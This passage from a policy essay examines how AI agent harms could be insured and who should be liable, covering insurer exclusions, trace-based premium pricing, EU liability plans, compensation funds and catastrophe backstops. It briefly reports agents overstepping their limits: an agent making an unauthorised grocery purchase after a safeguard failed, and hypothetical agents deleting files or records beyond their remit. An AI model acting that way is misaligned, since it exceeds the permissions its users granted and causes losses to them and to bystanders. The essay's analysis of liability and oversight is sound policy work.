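Case A is therefore probably insurable today if the policy has no AI exclusion, but Case B is more doubtful. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, describes a report by the insurer AXA XL on four ways AI could cause a loss, including a defective output and an outage at a major AI provider. AXA XL says each involves different policies but does not say which.

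BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reported in August that cyber insurers were debating whether an agent counts as an attacker and who is liable for what it does. An agent may not count as a "user" either, if the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor. The insurer Beazley has issued wording to clarify its cover, but *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that the wording deals with attackers who use AI and leaves questions open about the customer's own AI. Those are the questions a deployer most needs answered. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

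### Specialist cover

A small market in specialist policies has grown up alongside the exclusions. CSIS describes several of them.

| Insurer or agency | What it covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million; the customer must meet the AIUC-1 safety standard, with outside tests every quarter |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
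| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed target | Insurer and customer agree the target in advance |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium and large businesses |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

These limits would easily cover Case A or Case B, but they are far too small for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

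Developers' contracts can also limit how much a deployer's insurer recovers from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a deployer paid £20,000 in fees and its insurer paid a victim £100,000, the insurer could recover at most £20,000 through ordinary subrogation under that contract. A claim modelled on section 5 of Britain's 2018 Act would avoid the limit, because it relies on the rights of the victim, who never agreed to the contract. Such a statute could make deployers cheaper to insure, provided the developer was liable to the victim.

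CSIS warns that businesses will treat uninsurable uses of AI as if they were illegal. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham, who co-wrote the vehicle fund proposal, and Catherine Sharkey expect such worries to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims and predict a dedicated market like the one for cyber insurance. They are probably right about ordinary losses, since specialist insurers entered the market without government help. But CSIS has the better argument about a shared failure, which nobody yet insures on a large scale.

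### Four proposals to make AI easier to insure

CSIS first proposes a national database of AI incidents, modeled on the confidential system American pilots use to report near misses. Companies would report most incidents voluntarily in return for some legal protection, and a new law would require them to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. This is CSIS's most useful idea for an insurer-first regime, because no insurer can collect enough data alone and competing insurers have little reason to share theirs.

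Under the second proposal, state and federal officials would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be and require insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019. Some insurers would respond by adding exclusions, but deployers would at least learn before an accident that they weren't covered.

CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations that check AI systems against safety standards. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, paid for the paper. Connecticut has passed a law to license up to five such organisations from July 2027, and courts there will be able to give their findings weight as evidence. Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own checkers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the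 checkers will need a licence and cannot own shares in the companies they check, but the checkers would still want to keep their clients. Letting the insurer choose the checker would be a better safeguard, because the insurer loses money if the check is too lenient.

A bill in Ohio goes further and could weaken developers' incentives. It would have courts presume that a verified company was not liable for the kind of harm the check covered. A claimant could overcome this presumption only with strong evidence that the company had engaged in deliberate misconduct, misled the checker or concealed a serious risk. An insurer using the victim's rights to sue the developer would face the same obstacle. It could pay hundreds of victims of a plainly defective agent and recover nothing from the developer, so k, the share of the harm the developer pays for, would be close to zero.

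The fourth proposal, a government backstop, concerns losses too large for insurers to cover.

### Pricing from activity records

Experience rating relies on past accidents, but a deployer may have none for years. The agent's activity records give an insurer much more information. An agent that keeps trying to delete files outside its own folder is a bad risk even if it has not yet destroyed anything valuable.

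Xu and colleagues propose a way to set premiums from these records, which they call traces. They argue against setting one price per model, because a model that is harmless when it reads documents may cause large losses when it moves money. Their method prices each run of the agent according to the customer, the task and the agent's actions.

First, a program sorts every action in the log into types, such as reading, writing, sending a payment or deleting. It then scores each action on five features: how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly the log would link it to a loss. The program multiplies the other scores by the first, so an action that only reads data, which gets zero for the first, scores zero overall. That is a weakness, because an agent that reads confidential medical records without permission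 may already have caused an expensive breach.

Finally, the program combines the scores with the customer's circumstances and the policy terms to estimate the average claim:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

p is the chance of a loss, v is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused it, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible the customer pays first, and C is the policy limit. E denotes the average over possible loss sizes.

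Suppose the agent in Case B has a 1% chance of causing the £100,000 loss, v is 0.8, the deductible is £10,000, the customer bears 10% of the loss above the deductible, and the limit is £250,000. The expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × £90,000, or £648. If a confirmation step before mass deletions halves the chance of a loss, the expected claim falls to £324, and the insurer can afford to offer a discount to customers who add the step.

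Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated runs. A single price for every customer differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, while prices based on activity records differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers paid far too much and financial firms far too little. The low-risk customers would then stop buying insurance, and the price would rise for everyone else.

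The improvement is less impressive than it looks because Xu and colleagues calculated the losses with their own scoring rules instead of using real insurance claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sample labels unchanged, but they were checking that the labels were reasonable, not that the amounts of money were right. The risk score did only moderately well on 5,000 real runs of coding agents, ranking a dangerous run above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

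The results on preventing losses are more encouraging. Xu and colleagues used the scores in 1,000 real coding runs to decide when to step in before the agent acted. This cut the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers gave the same protection but had to review 51.3% of the runs, compared with 18.8% when using the scores. Better pricing alone did not prevent any losses, but the test did not let customers respond to a high premium by choosing a safer agent.

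Even with accurate prices, the simulated insurer had to charge extra for the worst cases to stay solvent. With a small extra charge, its premiums covered claims and costs only 23.8% of the time. A much larger charge raised that to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the cover.

The method works only for agents with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues consider a general-purpose agent uninsurable unless the deployer gives it a defined role, because an insurer would have no comparable records to learn from. For agents with such a role, the records could influence the developer. A model that takes fewer irreversible actions would be cheaper to insure and therefore easier to sell. An insurer with records from thousands of deployers could also notice a fault common to all of them and use the evidence in a recovery claim against the developer.

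### When insurance makes companies more careful

Trout's 2025 paper presents a general model of when insurance reduces harm. An insurer can inspect the company it covers, adjust the premium, refuse cover or pay for safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care.

An insurer can improve matters only where something has made a company too careless, such as a lack of assets, a race for customers, overconfidence or the hope of a government bailout. Trout thinks these problems are worst for rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers can punish a company whose product harms them, and it soon learns the cost of frequent accidents.

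How much effort insurers put into pricing a risk depends mainly on the size of the policy. A policy worth more than about $100 million gets detailed attention, while thousands of small ones get a standard form. Specialists do better than general insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, also have a good record. Trout cites studies in which insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful.

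Trout says that "no-fault" liability works best with this approach, because a company that cannot escape liability by arguing about fault has to reduce the harm. He appears to mean strict liability rather than a fund like New Zealand's, since elsewhere he makes the same argument for strict liability by name. Under negligence, an insurer that dominates the market may prefer to keep industry standards low, because courts often judge a company by what its competitors do. Trout expects national compensation funds to create the worst moral hazard. His example is the American oil spill fund, which depends mainly on a flat tax per barrel.

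Trout sees great potential in insurance for the most advanced AI, but thinks governments would have to make it compulsory to achieve that potential. He compares two ways of doing so. The first would require many developers and deployers to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. He expects this to do little for safety, because insurers would compete for customers and wait until claims came in to estimate the risk. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

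Trout prefers to require only the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. He expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. He doubts that ordinary insurers would sell much more than $500 million of cover, so the developers would have to form a mutual insurer or the government would have to force insurers to share the risk. Trout works for AIUC, so he has an interest in more AI insurance, though the company mainly sells smaller policies.

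An insurer-first regime for deployers would resemble the option Trout rejects, because it would spread modest policies across thousands of businesses. His criticism is sound about deployers, but he focuses on how insurers influence their own customers. An insurer-first regime would also give insurers claims against developers, which they could combine when many customers use the same model.

### Evidence that insurers monitor little

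The main sceptics are Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance in 2025. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers may also have helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, takes the opposite view. It credits cyber insurers' questionnaires and discounts with raising security standards across many businesses. But a questionnaire records what a company says about itself, and the article does not show that insured companies suffered fewer breaches than they otherwise would have.

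Insurers can price a whole market well without pricing individual customers well. Cyber insurance has been profitable in most years, so total premiums have been about right. But Schwarcz and Wolff found that premiums depended heavily on obvious facts such as a company's size and industry. A deployer that adds a check on mass deletions saves nothing if its premium depends only on turnover. Crude prices still discourage companies from using a dangerous technology too much, as Trout argues in reply, but they give nobody a reason to make the technology safer.

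Insurers have also missed some risks entirely. Few had priced a terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, or long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. Trout finds that they do much better once they recognise a danger, even if they are still unsure how likely it is. In a blog post for LawAI, he agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that many conditions must be met before insurers make AI safer.

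The sceptics are right about how most insurers behave now. With activity records, insurers could understand agents better than they ever understood their customers' computer security. But competition may stop them from using these records, because a deployer that dislikes sharing its logs can go to an insurer that only asks for a two-page form. If the law requires deployers to buy insurance, it should also require insurers to collect a minimum set of records.

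### Losses too large for the market

The simplest way to make a very large risk insurable is to cap liability. With a cap of £500 million, an insurer knows the most it can lose, but a developer has no financial reason to prevent harm above that amount. Weil and colleagues would instead expand punitive damages to deal with uninsurable catastrophes. This would give the developer a financial reason to prevent larger harms, but only up to the value of its assets.

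In a mutual pool, developers would insure each other. They understand the technology better than any outside insurer and, like the owners of nuclear reactors, would have reason to worry about each other's carelessness. But if five developers shared every loss equally, each would pay only a fifth of the harm from its own models. The pool would therefore have to charge riskier members more, and members would have to show their safety records to competitors. Five members would also spread the risk much less than thousands of motorists do.

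Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, spreads large losses around the world. This works well for hurricanes, because one in Florida does not cause another in Japan, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses in both places on the same day. Reinsurance also makes the first insurer less careful. An insurer that passes on 90% of every loss gains little from checking its customers' agents, unless the reinsurer requires it to.

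The last option is for the state to cover the largest losses. Britain set up a terrorism reinsurance pool in 1993, after bombings in London drove insurers out of the market, and the United States created a terrorism backstop after the 2001 attacks. For AI, CSIS favours layered cover like that under the Price-Anderson Act. It cites a report co-written by AIUC, major insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, then government cover for losses beyond that. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a $1.4 billion claim.

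A developer that expects a government backstop to cover the worst losses has less reason to prevent them, and it receives valuable protection for free. CSIS overlooks this effect on behaviour when it says that the backstop would cost nothing if a catastrophe never happened. The government could charge each developer a fee based on its risk, but it would need the same information that insurers lack now.

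## Compensation schemes proposed for AI harm

Proposals for compensating AI harm differ mainly in where the money comes from. Some rely on compulsory insurance or a public fund, while others keep ordinary lawsuits and make developers pay more when they lose. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) was the proposal most similar to Britain's vehicle law.

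| Proposal | Who pays the victim | Who pays in the end | Lawsuits | What keeps developers careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance (EU, 2020) | The operator or its insurer | Operators, through premiums and claims against each other | Survive | Premiums and recovery claims |
| Fund that pays and then recovers | The fund | The responsible company, if the fund can recover | Survive | Recovery claims |
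| State fund for supervised tests | The state | Taxpayers, perhaps with help from industry | Undecided | Mainly supervision |
| Capped liability for catastrophes | The developer or its insurer | The developer, up to the cap | Survive against the developer only | Premiums and inspections |
| Government indemnity | The government | Developers, through fees | Survive against the developer only | Fees based on estimated risk |
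| Extra punitive damages | The developer | The developer, up to its assets | Survive, with larger awards | The size of the awards |

### The European Parliament's plan

In October 2020 the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25 to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for a regulation on AI liability. Parliament compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car. A "frontend operator" benefits from using the system and has some control over its risks, like the warehouse company in Case A. A "backend operator" continuously defines the system's features and provides data and support, as a developer does when it runs an agent as an online service.

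Under the European Parliament's plan, operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and would have had to carry liability insurance. The Commission would have listed these systems and reviewed the list at least every six months. For other systems, courts would have presumed that the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had taken proper care. The plan would have capped strict liability at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. In Case B, the deployer would have been strictly liable if the Commission had listed that kind of agent as high-risk. Otherwise, it could have escaped liability by proving that it had taken proper care.

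A victim could have claimed the whole loss from either operator. The operators could then have recovered from each other according to how much control each had over the risk. If the warehouse company's insurer had paid the visitor €100,000 and the developer had 70% of the control, the insurer could have sought €70,000 from the developer without proving carelessness or a defect. That would have been far easier than a claim under Britain's section 5.

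An exception for backend operators that also counted as producers would have removed much of this advantage. Product liability law would have applied to them instead, so the insurer would have had to prove a defect. The European Parliament wanted the definition of a producer to include developers, programmers and service providers, which would probably have covered most companies that build agents.

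The European Parliament also admitted that insurers lacked data on AI and that operators might choose the cheapest policy instead of the best one. But it rejected a publicly financed EU fund to fill gaps in cover, and asked the Commission to work with insurers on better data and pricing models. Six years later insurers still have little data, so an early insurance requirement might have kept some operators from using high-risk AI.

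### What the European Union did instead

In 2022 the Commission proposed a much narrower law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault easier to prove and left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. Agence Europe's *AI Liability Directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports that a study by the European Parliament's research service recommended that the Commission return to the 2020 plan. But the Parliament's internal market committee thought even the narrower law was premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

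The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). In December, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

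Andrea Bertolini, a law professor, called for strict liability for high-risk AI in a July 2025 study for the European Parliament. But he considered this directive, in its original form, worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules* adds that the Parliament had supported compulsory insurance and compensation mechanisms for robots as early as 2017, before EU lawmakers turned to safety regulation.

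Europeans harmed by AI will rely on national law and the new Product Liability Directive. The directive makes defects easier to prove but does not require anyone to buy insurance.

### Lawsuits, immunity or a fund

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three approaches to harm from AI agents: lawsuits, immunity in return for safeguards, and no-fault funds. In one example, a reporter's OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission when OpenAI's safeguard against unapproved purchases failed.

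Lawsuits over losses like this could fail because the user was partly to blame. The reporter had logged the agent into a grocery account that held his payment details. Suppose an agent wastes $10,000 and a court finds the user 40% at fault. In most American states the user would receive $6,000, but in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. If the user were 55% at fault, the claim would fail in another 33 states. Haykel suggests presuming the developer liable if the agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice.

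This problem mostly affects people who use agents. The visitor in Case A and the company in Case B had no part in setting up the agent, so a court would seldom have reason to blame them.

Two bills from 2025 took the immunity approach. California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against injury and property claims if a licensed private body certified their safety measures. The federal RISE Act would have protected developers from claims over errors when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals used their products, provided the developers published detailed documentation. The professionals would have remained responsible. Haykel doubts that AI safety testing is mature enough to justify immunity, since even OpenAI's safeguard failed in the egg purchase.

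A narrower option that Haykel discusses would protect a certified developer only from claims by its own customers, leaving strangers free to sue. This is better than general immunity because customers can negotiate or choose another agent, while the visitor in Case A can do neither. The narrower option would also preserve an insurer's claim against the developer if, as in Britain, that claim were based on the victim's rights.

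The third approach is a no-fault fund with fixed payments for different kinds of loss. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot, such as one covering unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount by financial agents. If membership were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out to avoid paying for riskier competitors. Developers might also spend less on safety if the fund paid for their mistakes.

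To address this moral hazard, Haykel proposes a hybrid based on the American oil spill fund, which pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Trout criticizes the same fund for its flat tax on each barrel, but the recovery claim does give an oil company a reason to prevent spills.

The oil spill fund does not have to prove carelessness, because American law generally makes a ship's owner or operator strictly liable for a spill. A fund for AI agents would usually have to prove negligence or a defect, as British motor insurers do. Haykel's hybrid would therefore need strict liability, or at least a presumption against the developer, to keep developers careful.

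### A state fund for supervised tests

In a regulatory sandbox, selected companies test a new product in real conditions under a regulator's supervision, with temporary exemptions from some rules. The companies typically remain liable for harm to outsiders. Tran's 2025 paper argues that victims still often receive slow or inadequate compensation, partly because the exemptions can limit what they may claim. It proposes a state-backed no-fault fund. If the warehouse in Case A were part of a sandbox with such a fund, the visitor could apply for compensation without proving negligence or a defect.

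Tran argues mainly that the state should help to pay because it helps to create the risk by designing and supervising the test. A fund would also spare victims from having to explain how an opaque system failed, reduce the burden on small companies and make the public more willing to accept testing.

Tran models the fund on the American vaccine programme, which vaccine makers pay for through a tax, but the public would pay for Tran's fund. The paper leaves open how much industry should contribute and whether the fund would replace lawsuits or work alongside them.

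In the later paper, Tran objects to public funding. Tran warns that state-backed schemes risk "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized", and argues that AI companies do not provide a public good as clearly as vaccine makers do. Tran makes an exception where the government is closely involved in the risky activity, as in sandboxes.

That exception justifies paying the victim promptly, but not excusing the company from payment. The state could pay the victim and reclaim part of the money from the company, or charge an entry fee that rises with the risk of the test. Otherwise, the company's main reason to be careful would be the regulator's power to stop the test. Charging small companies a small fee would be a mistake, because a company with few assets already has the least to lose from an accident.

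### Harm that crosses borders

Tran (2026) asks who should pay when an AI system built in one country causes harm in another. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients may have a claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything.

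During the Covid-19 pandemic, Covax (an international vaccine-sharing programme) and UN agencies set up no-fault compensation that covered people even in countries with weak courts. The Paris Convention on nuclear accidents provides for at least €700 million of private cover, then at least €500 million at the national level and at least €300 million from member states jointly, or €1.5 billion in total. A separate treaty, the Vienna Convention, lets each country set its own limits.

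Tran doubts that AI could easily follow either model. The nuclear treaties direct every claim to the plant's operator, a large company that is easy to find. The equivalent company for an AI system may be a start-up that could not pay. Countries with no AI industry may also object to paying for other countries' accidents, and the United States and China may be too suspicious of each other to agree on a treaty. Tran therefore sets out principles without proposing a particular institution.

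A single country could act sooner by charging whoever supplies foreign AI agents within its borders, much as the United States taxes imported vaccines. That would fill the gap in New Zealand's scheme, which collects nothing from an overseas developer with no staff or vehicles there. The charge would be harder to collect on models that people download for free.

### Capped liability for catastrophes

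Trout's proposal in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* covers a much smaller group of companies, the developers of the most advanced models. It would make them strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would cap this liability and require insurance for it. It would also make the liability exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, even if a deployer had made the mistake.

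Trout argues that a high cap on liability, combined with compulsory insurance, would increase what a company has at stake, even though a cap seems to invite carelessness about any harm above it. This is because bankruptcy already limits what the company can pay. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and its model could do $100 billion of harm. Without insurance, the share of the harm it pays for, k, is 0.2. If the law required $50 billion of cover and the insurer priced it accurately, k would rise to 0.5.

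That much cover would be hard to buy, since Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million. Even the $2 billion minimum in his 2025 paper would hardly change what the largest developers stand to lose, because they could already pay that much themselves. The insurer's inspections would matter more. Trout describes how the nuclear industry's own inspection body once shared its unheeded warnings with a power company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of two senior executives.

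Exclusive liability makes cover cheaper, because insurers don't have to insure several companies against the same disaster. But it also removes a deployer's legal reason to be careful. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply, and that deployers can do less as systems become more autonomous. That is plausible if a model helps someone design a weapon, but less so if a power company gives an agent unrestricted control of the grid.

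### The government as insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for losses too large for any insurer. Developers would pay a fee, based on estimated risk, for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and the government would cover their liability for a disaster. Trout contrasts this with the government's old fee for nuclear plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave its operator no reason to run it more safely.

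The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's. An answer scores higher if it is more common than respondents predicted. If they expected 10% of the group to put the risk at one in a thousand, and 20% did, that answer would score well. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do the same.

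Developers would still want to report a low risk to reduce their fees. Trout would therefore make independent experts the large majority of respondents, fine companies that colluded, and consider ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. If all the experts are guessing, the survey will only give an average of their honest guesses.

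The fees would help pay for safety research through "quadratic financing", which gives more public money to projects with many supporters. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, including $12 million from the programme. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the programme would add nothing. The formula therefore rewards developers for supporting research that helps all of them.

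The programme's main strength is that developers pay before anything goes wrong. No court or fund could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that destroyed most of society, but a fee could still discourage a company from risking one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly argues that a government should commit to covering extreme losses in advance, because it can then demand security measures, transparency and contributions in return. If it waits until a disaster, it will probably have to help anyway, without having obtained any of these.

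### Stronger lawsuits

Gabriel Weil proposes using lawsuits to address the same uninsurable risks. As Trout describes the proposal, courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind correlated with an uninsurable catastrophe. Suppose courts expect 1,000 such cases for every catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm for which nobody could collect damages. An extra $100 million in each case would make developers pay for that harm in advance. The claimant would sue the developer in the ordinary way and could receive far more than the original loss.

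Trout makes four objections to Weil's proposal. American constitutional law may not allow damages for harm that has not happened, and courts may not find smaller harms that reliably signal a larger danger. Juries' estimates would also vary widely, and developers might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety. The concern about estimates applies to Trout's own programme too, since nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. But with a regular survey, developers would at least know the price before they trained a model, whereas under Weil's proposal they would learn it from a verdict years later. Lawsuits can, however, reveal a company's failures, which a government fee would not.

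Many scholars want strict liability because they think AI is too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect. Geistfeld, by contrast, accepts that strict liability might make AI safer but thinks people could still lose overall, because they would pay twice to insure the same injury. His views matter in the United States because he is a reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose statements of the law often influence courts.

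Recovery claims could reduce this double payment. If a health insurer can reclaim a $20,000 hospital bill from the developer's insurer, it can charge lower premiums, though both insurers will spend money on the claim. Geistfeld's argument is also weaker for losses that people rarely insure, such as the deleted records in Case B.

### The American dispute in late 2026

US politicians are arguing over a more basic question, whether to use existing liability law or write new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better. President Trump has rejected new safeguards and says the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

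On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a security breach, the administration's new AI task force warned companies that they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that did not. Eastland also reports that some legal experts doubt current laws on cybersecurity and defective products would let the federal government hold AI agents accountable for harm. State officials may act sooner. Axios reported in August that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in.

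The administration's approach does not settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay. Eastland notes that both influence how a model behaves and that there are few precedents for harm by agents. Anat Lior told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the fit between existing liability law and general-purpose AI as uncertain, because so many companies are involved and outsiders know little about how developers manage risk.

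*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, says that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly addressing liability for autonomous agents' actions. That is true at the national level, though California's AB 316 already stops companies from blaming the AI itself. The handbook advises businesses to assume that the deployer will be liable unless a contract provides otherwise. If courts take the same view, deployers will have to buy the insurance, and developers will lose money from accidents mainly when customers choose a safer agent or an insurer recovers its payout from them.
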